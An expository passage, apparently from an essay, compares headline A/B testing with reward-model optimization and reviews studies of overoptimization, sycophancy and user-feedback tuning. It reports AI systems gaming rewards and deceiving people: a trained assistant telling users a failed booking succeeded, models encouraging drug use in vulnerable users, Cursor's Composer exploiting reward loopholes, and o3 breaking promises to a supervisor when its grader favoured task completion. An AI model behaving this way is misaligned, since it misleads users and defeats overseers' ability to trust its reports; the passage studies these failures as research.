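The winner's curse is regressional, and the exaggeration example is extremal. The rare bonuses are also regressional because they are independent of value, but they do far more damage than normal noise.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to address because Bayesian statistics can correct for it, as shrinkage does for headline scores. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change outside the observed range. For example, an editor who has tested only mild exaggeration has no data on the effects of extreme exaggeration.

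### How much pressure four headlines apply

Researchers often measure optimization pressure by the KL divergence between the texts that survive selection and those the writer or model originally produced. Best-of-n, which means producing *n* candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, has a simple formula. Rank every possible text by score and let *u* be its position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A random text is equally likely to be anywhere, but the best of *n* has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is therefore

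$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| Candidates | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

A typical Upworthy test compared four headlines, which amounts to an optimization pressure of about 0.64. Even if drafting and testing together had always found the best of 25 drafts, the pressure would have been 2.3, well below the 5.9 from choosing the best of a thousand samples.

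The formula assumes all candidates are different. If a model always writes the same headline, choosing among 1,000 copies changes nothing, so the divergence is zero. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate.

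### The experiment with a "gold" reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens under much stronger optimization. This is difficult with human judges, because measuring the true quality of the answers at every stage takes an enormous number of judgments. The OpenAI team therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the true quality.

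The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. They recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

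The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how fast the benefit erodes. Each method has its own α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

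Suppose the best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values. Choosing among four candidates then gives a gain of 0.67, only 16% less than it would be without the β term. Choosing among 1,000 gives 1.25, about half of what it would be without that term. With 60,000 candidates, which is past the peak of the curve, the gain falls to 1.16.

The team tried several formulas before picking these, so a good fit alone would not be very convincing. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at very small *d*, where its slope is infinite.

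Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved results substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as the smaller model's.

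Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize. The rise of "shocking" in the Yale experiment implied a divergence of at least 1.5, which matches choosing the best of 11. But tuning may also need more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so the actual pressure could have been lower than that comparison suggests.

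Every label in this experiment correctly marked the answer with the higher gold score, so answers that won by luck can't have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data.

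Optimizing harder can also make answers worse under direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to models tuned with such methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The curve fits well, but a quadratic in *d* fits about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

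### Does a decline always come?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall of the real outcome inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it happens only under some conditions. If a reward model scores every text too high by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n picks the best candidate no matter how many there are.

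Gui and colleagues describe exactly what a decline requires. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true value of texts at position *u* in the score ranking. The expected true value of the best of *n* is then

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The winner's average true value can fall as *n* grows only if *Q* turns down somewhere, so that a higher score goes with a lower true value. When *n* is large, the very top of the ranking matters most. With 64 candidates, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of texts. A scoring fault in that top 1% barely changes a reward model's average accuracy, which is what most benchmarks report. A fault confined to the top thousandth does little harm until there are hundreds of candidates.

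*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of such a fault. A model has three possible outputs. Two of them appear 49% of the time each and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6, which the proxy ranks correctly. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true value of 0.4, but gets the highest proxy score. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives an average true value of 0.74 with one sample and 0.84 with four, because selection usually removes the 0.6 output. With 100 samples the average falls to 0.47, because the samples then usually include the 0.4 output, which is selected whenever it appears.

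To check whether real reward models have faults like this, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that an open reward model gave to 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were approximately normal, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors have light tails too. They therefore think that the decline in the gold-reward experiment came from errors that depend on a text's true value.

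This dependence can be subtle. In one of their examples, true values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's scores have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for texts within one standard deviation of the average, and no error for all other texts. The error averages zero for good, bad and ordinary texts, and it has light tails. But nearly all of the very highest scores go to ordinary texts with large errors, so the true gain eventually falls toward zero as optimization gets stronger.

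Something similar happens when a reward model is less consistent about wrong answers than about correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that both groups' scores follow normal curves. If correct answers score higher by *D* on average, but the standard deviation of wrong answers is larger by *S*, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct answer at roughly

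$$n^* = e^{(D/S)^2/2}$$

Suppose that correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, they catch up at about 7 candidates. At 1.3, they catch up at about 260, and at 1.2, at about 270,000. The formula is approximate, especially when there are few candidates, but it shows how two reward models that seem almost equally good can fail at very different numbers of candidates.

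In practice, declines seem uncommon at moderate optimization pressure. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model, using 32 answers to each prompt. The few failures they found at the top of the ranking were all in code generation. But 32 answers correspond to a divergence of only 2.5, so we can't tell from these data what happens with thousands of answers.

They also had four reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. When the reward models saw both question and answer, accuracy did not clearly decline as the number of candidates grew. When one of them, Tulu, saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. But hiding the question's text while keeping its place in the input produced no clear decline, so the unfamiliar format seems to have caused the drop, rather than the missing information.

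Optimizing harder can make the outcome worse even when the reward model's average error is small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a worst case for best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of *n* candidates. In that case, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at least about 0.17 times the reward model's error times √*n*. With an error of 0.1, the shortfall is at least about 0.17 at 100 candidates and 0.53 at 1,000. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* does as well as any method at beating other answers, but a larger *n* can still make the results worse.

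A KL penalty, which developers rely on to prevent overoptimization, doesn't help if the scores have heavy tails. Suppose that one text in a million scores 1,000 points above average. A model that writes such texts one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1 point, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. That is less than a hundredth of the divergence from picking the best of four headlines, and the other 99.9% of the model's texts are no better than before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that using a different divergence can keep scores from inflating without limit.

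### How far headline tests resemble reward models

Headline tests and reward models both select text using noisy human reactions, and the mathematics can be very similar. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-reward experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates. They compared the results to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to what a headline test does.

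In their simplified model, the gain in true value can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true values, *K* the KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of all texts that could answer a given request. For the best of four headlines, *K* is 0.64 and the first limit is 1.13σ. A perfect judge of four headlines would gain 1.03σ, so the bound is quite tight even for such a small test.

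The other limit is the amount of data. As Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so 500 times as much data brings only a moderate improvement. The logarithm without the root fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. The pattern also held when noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, a higher error rate than the 19% to 26% estimated for winners among all Upworthy pairs. Random label errors evidently don't ruin a reward model if there are enough comparisons.

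But a score can be wrong for several reasons, and they behave differently in a headline test and a reward model.

| Source of error | In a headline test | In a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in who clicks | New in every test | Fixed in the training labels |
| Wrong prediction of reactions | None, because readers react themselves | The same text gets the same wrong score every time |
| Reactions that don't match readers' interests | Present | Present |

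Testing a headline on new readers can show that it won by luck. Rescoring a text won't catch a reward model's error in the same way, because the model that gave "message message pity" 0.99996 out of 1 would give it the same score every time. Training could therefore keep moving toward similar nonsense.

Scoring text with a reward model also takes very few resources. A developer can use one to score 1,000 candidates for every request, while testing 1,000 headlines for one story, each shown as often as the average Upworthy arm, would take about 3.6 million impressions. The entire archive contains only enough impressions for about 150 such tests.

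If the target is simply clicks, testing more headlines should keep raising the winner's true click rate, provided that each headline gets enough readers and the randomization works. This is because the noise in a measured click rate is close to normal, while the true differences between headlines have heavy tails. The noise is also slightly larger for headlines with higher click rates, but this is harmless.

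Developers can make a reward model more like a headline test by collecting fresh human reactions and retraining it. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to four would add as much as going from four to sixteen. This estimate depends on α and β staying the same in every round, which nobody had tested. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing benefits from repeated retraining.

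Testing on new readers can't correct the error in the last row of the table, because they will click on an exaggerated headline for the same reasons as the previous readers. The gold-reward experiment can't measure this error because it defines the gold score as the truth, and the Upworthy archive doesn't record what happens after the click. Choosing the winner of a single four-headline test exploits the error only a little, but the effect accumulates if writers copy the winners for months.

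## Do assistants tuned on users' reactions show the same pattern?

An Upworthy editor could read an exaggerated headline before choosing it, but a company that tunes a chatbot on its users' reactions changes millions of answers that nobody there will read. The company may not notice what those reactions have rewarded until the new version is in use, as happened to OpenAI in April 2025.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

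OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals. For an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update reached everyone on April 25. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

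OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations of the update on fixed sets of questions looked good, but none measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, this was clearly a mistake. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

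The A/B test measured real people's reactions through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of reaction that the training had rewarded. The main problem was a gap between proxy and target rather than noise, so a larger test would probably have shown more precisely that people liked the flattery. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

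It is less clear how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't separate these causes.

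### What a heart rewards

Meta ran a much better controlled experiment on its own chatbot. Users of Meta AI can react to a message with a heart, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts from a million messages. They then tuned three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts relative to scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

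| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as others to get one. The model tuned hardest on hearts therefore started saying goodbye unprompted. One user who kept typing gibberish got a goodbye every time.

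Few of the extra hearts came from the goodbyes. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total, while the total rose 28%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. The largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual company, where people may want a warmer tone.

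Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at the lower weight. That seems too favorable, because in one of their own examples from that version, a user says hello and the model answers that it was nice chatting. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the untuned one.

This case shows noise as well as a gap between proxy and target. The 28% gain is much less likely to be noise than the gain at the lower weight, which is 97 hearts, with a p-value of 0.034 and a 95% interval from 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned whole users to versions, so one person who gives hearts freely can add several to the same version.

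Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. If the share of a user's messages that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. But the most heavily tuned version raised that share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if giving hearts caused people to stay, which this correlation can't show, the odds would rise by about 0.02%. The team doesn't report whether people in the experiment came back more often.

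Its reward model still predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Averaging over 10,000 prompts removes most of the noise in single predictions, so a reward model can rank whole chatbots well even if it is often wrong about a single message, but averaging doesn't make hearts a better measure of helpfulness.

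### Different answers for different people

A chatbot can adapt its answer to the person asking, whereas a headline is the same for every reader. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on why this matters. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers. They then trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process with the updated model.

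In one setting, simulated users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for approving of it. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage the habit. In another, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

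The team then made only 2% of the users in the first setting reward harmful approval. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others proper advice. It could tell them apart because their background descriptions portrayed the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such an explicit hint.

This would be hard to detect from an average. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with vulnerable users, and this model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Upworthy's totals also hide differences between readers, but the worst outcome there is a headline that annoys some of them.

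Attempts to prevent the harm only partly worked. Even when as much as 75% of the training data was safety examples, the training did little to protect users who wanted approval. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about the error, but the assistant instead tried to talk users out of their trips.

The experiment shows a gap between proxy and target, but it used simulated people whom the researchers had set up to reward bad answers. It therefore shows what training can do with such users but doesn't measure how many there are. The complaints about GPT-4o a few months later were similar, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had targeted particular users.

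### Audiences that can't check the facts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned two small models to win over an audience instead of a single user. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. Training then made the models more likely to write the version that the majority chose. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, GPT-4o checked texts about new products, candidates and stories for false claims and other harms.

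The paper's abstract sometimes pairs a gain from one model or method with a harm from another. All results in the table come from the second method and compare each tuned model with its untuned original.

| Task and model | Tuned model's win rate | Texts with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
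| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of these changes are tiny. El and Zou report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, but with 1,024 products that means going from about 23 pitches to about 27, which could easily be chance. They repeated the check three times with similar results, which shows that GPT-4o judges the same texts consistently but not that another 1,024 products would give the same rise. Qwen's false social media posts increased from about 17 to 49, roughly four standard errors, so that change is almost certainly real. Harm rose in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, which is better evidence than most of the individual figures.

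The simulated audience was given only the competing texts, not the product description or news article behind them, so it could not detect when a tuned model invented a silicone case for a watch or raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Upworthy's readers also reacted to headlines without seeing the articles behind them.

Winning didn't require false claims, though, since Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer of them. El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and the participants chose the tuned version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the gain with simulated shoppers carried over to humans. But Llama's false claims barely changed in this task, so the result doesn't show that people reward deception. Overall, the study shows a gap between proxy and target in a simulated audience, although its results are too noisy to measure most of the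 harms precisely.

### A headline test for whole models

People's reactions are also used to compare finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use for preference pairs. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

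Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had tested many private variants on the site and could publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. As in headline tests, the winning variant's score tends to overstate how good it is, an effect known as the winner's curse. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

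To measure the effect, the team secretly entered the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. By the published error margins, the first gap is 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The second is 2.2, so those versions probably differ.

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that even 50 variants with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new visitors voted. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena also objected that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants.

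A rough calculation suggests both figures can be right. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure. For the best of 20 models to lead by 50 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 27, and nearly all of the lead would come from real differences between the models. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much a company's variants differ, and Arena says the spread used in the simulation was arbitrary.

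Luck matters more early on. The two identical models had standard errors of about 11 points each. With errors that large, the top-scoring of 27 identical variants would look 22 points better than it was. Arena has since promised that if a company tested more than ten variants at once, it will label such scores provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

As with headlines, new votes correct for luck but not for a preference that most voters share. The operators see that preference as the target. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing helps companies satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing". That defense is fair if people can tell from one exchange which model serves them better. They can judge an answer's tone from one exchange, but often not whether it is true.

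The clearest sign of a gap between ranking and users' experience came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which rose to second place although many users didn't find it that good. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* notes that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get, which may explain the gap. We can't tell from this case how much that tuning helped, or whether it made the answers less accurate.

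To test how far a model can adapt to the site, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in its training data from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. But Arena points out that this test uses 500 fixed requests and a language model as judge. The result therefore shows that a model can adapt to the requests people make on the site, which is different from learning to please the voters. The leaderboard itself, which uses real people's votes, gives clear evidence of noise but less clear evidence of a gap between proxy and target.

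### When the user has to live with the answer

The training signal can also be closer to the result. Cursor makes a programming tool with a model called Composer, which edits users' code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company turns users' behavior into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours. AI Beat (2026) noted that this means several meaningful changes to the model a day.

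In an A/B test with real users, edits by the retrained model stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. This is some of the better evidence that user feedback can improve an assistant, because someone who keeps an edit usually has to work with it. But the company gives no sample sizes or error margins, and the new version was also 10.3% faster, which could itself have made users less annoyed.

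Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's code-suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, not far below the number of impressions in the whole Upworthy archive. Noise is a smaller problem at that scale, but Composer's team still calls its reward noisy and needs large batches of data to make progress.

The team also found two loopholes in the reward. The team had been discarding conversations in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model could avoid a bad score by issuing one on a task it was likely to fail. Training made invalid commands more common until the team counted them as failures. Composer also started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply before the team changed the reward.

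That second loophole could also improve one of the published results. If a model edits only when success is likely, more of its edits will survive, even if it helps less often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks sooner than a simulation does, and that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The argument is correct, but in these loopholes the reward did not capture what users want. Cursor was not free of the problem, but its experience is encouraging because it noticed the loopholes and fixed them.

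### Training that makes the grader matter more

Composer may have just picked up two habits that happened to avoid penalties. More generally, training could produce a model that works out whatever its grader rewards and does that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this second possibility on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

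This is difficult to test, because a model that serves its developer behaves like one that serves its grader whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate the two, the team at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only with a certain editing tool, and made them promise a supervisor not to use it.

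| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, a change too large to be noise with about 300 trials for each figure. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Most tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, did too, although the change was small or uncertain on some programming tasks. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the preference changed much less during training, so the late version hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

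The result is a strong example of a gap between proxy and target, but it comes from one training run graded by an automated program rather than by real or simulated people. Nobody has run the same test on a chatbot before and after tuning it on users' thumbs or heart reactions. If that tuning has the same effect, the model's honesty could come to depend on whether it predicts a reward from users.

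## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

Corrections for noise make a score more accurate, but they don't help if the score rewards the wrong thing. Remedies for that problem usually require more resources and work less reliably.

### Measuring the winner again

The simplest way to correct for the winner's curse is to retest the headlines on new readers and ignore the first scores. For an average four-headline Upworthy test, this would take about 14,000 more impressions, and the story might be old by the time the retest finished.

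A publisher can get much of the information a retest would give while losing few clicks, because it shows the winner to its remaining readers anyway. It only has to show the other headlines to a few of them for comparison. If the winner's true lead is 6%, as in the earlier four-headline example, showing the other headlines to 5% of the remaining readers would lose about 0.3% of clicks.

An analyst who has no new readers can use cross-fitting. The analyst picks the winner using half of the existing readers and measures it in the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Berman and colleagues find that the average error is close to zero when the options are nearly tied. However, the analyst chooses less well, because each winner is picked from half the data. If the true gap between two average Upworthy arms is 0.4 percentage points, choosing with half the readers raises the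 expected loss from 0.03 to 0.07 points.

An editor can avoid that loss by using data from all the readers to choose the headline and cross-fitting only to estimate the gain, though the estimate will be a little low. In the four-headline example, the winners are really 6.1% better on average. The average estimate would be 4.7% with cross-fitting, compared with 17.4% from the raw scores. For any one story, the cross-fitted estimate would still typically be off by about 14% of the click rate. Over 1,000 tests, the random error in the average gain would shrink to about 0.4%, so the method is mainly useful for judging a whole testing program.

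Bootstrap correction uses all the data both to pick the winner and to estimate its rate. A computer draws simulated readers at random from the real ones, finds the headline that wins among them, and records how far its score exceeds its rate in the original data. It repeats this many times and subtracts the average excess. The method treats measured gaps between headlines as real, so if luck has spread the scores of equally good headlines apart, the simulated contests are too one-sided and the correction is too small. Drawing fewer simulated readers each time can fix this, but Berman and colleagues found that it can also overcorrect, and there is no theoretical rule for how many to draw.

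A publisher can also plan a test in advance to both choose the better option and measure how well it performs. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025) explain in *MUSE* that choosing between two options works best when both get plenty of people, but measuring the winner precisely requires more people in the winning group. Their design compromises by assigning more people to the more promising option partway through. Upworthy split its readers evenly, which suited an editor who only had to choose.

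### Three errors and the methods that suit them

The right correction depends on what the publisher wants to know. Berman and colleagues distinguish the error about the chosen option (its score minus its own true rate), the error about the best option (the same score minus the true rate of whichever option is really best) and regret, which is the true rate lost by not choosing the best. The score appears in both errors, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

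$$\text{error about the chosen} - \text{error about the best} = \text{regret}$$

In the four-headline example, subtracting 11.3 points from the winner's score gives the right forecast for the chosen headline, on average, but that forecast is 4.2 points (11.3 − 7.1) below what the best headline would achieve. A single corrected score can't be right for both unless the editor always picks the best headline.

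Berman and colleagues compared the corrections in simulations, including one with effects like those on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. In that simulation, 82% of the versions had no effect. The table shows which method had the smallest average error or regret.

| What the publisher asks | Quantity | Small to moderate gaps | Simulated platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will the chosen headline do? | Error about the chosen | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting |
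| How well could the best headline do? | Error about the best | Bootstrap | Cross-fitting or shrinkage |
| Which headline should run? | Regret | No correction | No correction |

The main simulations used 100 people or fewer, but the results depend mostly on the size of a gap relative to its standard error. The typical true gap between two Upworthy headlines is about 1.4 standard errors, between the small and moderate effects in the 100-person simulations. For a winner as clear as the cartoon headline, Berman and colleagues recommend no correction.

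A method with no average error can still be far off in each case. On the simulated platform, shrinkage usually had the smallest squared error, which penalizes large misses in either direction. Some corrections also add variance, so a publisher testing whether a new headline beats the one already running may get an estimate too uncertain to confirm a real improvement.

### Shrinkage that spares large effects

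Shrinkage needs no extra readers, only a record of past tests, and Coey and Hung have already tried it on Upworthy's. But ordinary shrinkage cuts huge effects too much when the true effects have heavy tails. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a method for Meta that adjusts the amount of shrinkage to each result. If *x* is the measured effect, σ its standard error and τ the spread of true effects in past experiments, the estimate is

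$$x\,\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}, \qquad v = \frac{x^2+\tau^2}{4}$$

A large *x* makes *v* large, so the method leaves most of a large effect in place. It works well on the invented heavy-tailed headlines from earlier, where the standard error was 0.29 points:

| Estimate of the true difference | Test measured 0.4 points | Test measured 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shrinkage | 0.29 | 1.47 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.22 | 1.85 |
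| Best possible estimate | 0.16 | 1.84 |

Meta later repeated 167 of its experiments, testing the same change on new people. The uncorrected results differed from those of the repeats by 0.128 percentage points on average. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this error to 0.112 points, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it to 0.101, 21% below the uncorrected figure. Because the repeats were noisy too, even the true effects would not have matched them exactly, so hybrid shrinkage probably removed more than 21% of the avoidable error.

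In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that 90% intervals had 92% coverage without correction and 91% with either kind of shrinkage. So the uncorrected intervals reached their nominal coverage in this collection, although the winner's curse should make them miss more often. The bias may have been modest because the 167 experiments included some that hadn't won.

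The hybrid method has a serious weakness, because it can correct too little when a large result is due to luck. For the 55% gain from rounded buttons, ordinary shrinkage gave a forecast close to what the repeat experiments found, but the hybrid formula predicts 29%. The method suits a company whose experiments are large enough that a huge effect is probably real, but it is riskier for a publisher whose tests stopped after a few dozen clicks.

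Shrinkage also assumes that the publisher counts every test of a headline, including the losses. Mudd and colleagues point out that someone who tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successes needs a further correction. Upworthy's editors sometimes retested packages, so this correction could matter for anyone who pools those tests.

### A 29% gain that shrank to 13%

Small errors can add up when each winner becomes the starting point for the next test. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They improved its system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the language model how to behave, over eight rounds. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and wrote new prompts, and clinicians reviewed them. The company then tested one to three of these against the current prompt for about 48 hours and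 kept the one with the largest gain in the share of users who came back the next day.

Seven rounds produced a winner, though only two of the gains were statistically convincing on their own. The measured gains compounded to 29.4%. But the typical standard error of a gain was 3.05%, larger than the estimated 1.88% spread in the true effects of the 19 candidate prompts. Shrinkage reduced the total to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A simulation that repeated the selection with the same amount of noise gave 11.1%. So roughly 40% to 45% of the measured gain remained after correction.

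In the first round, for example, the winner measured 5.91% better with a standard error of 5%, and shrinkage reduced that gain to 1.63%. Zhu and colleagues shrank each gain toward the average candidate's effect, which they estimated at 1.02%, and most of the 1.63% came from that average rather than from the test result. The average is uncertain by roughly 0.8 points. Shrinking the same seven gains toward zero gives a total of only about 7.7%, so the corrected figure depends heavily on the belief that a typical new prompt is an improvement.

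Keeping one group of users on the original prompt throughout would have settled the question. The company had a policy against this because it did not want to leave people on a prompt it believed was worse. Next-day returns across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was changing in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation.

### Limiting how far the model moves

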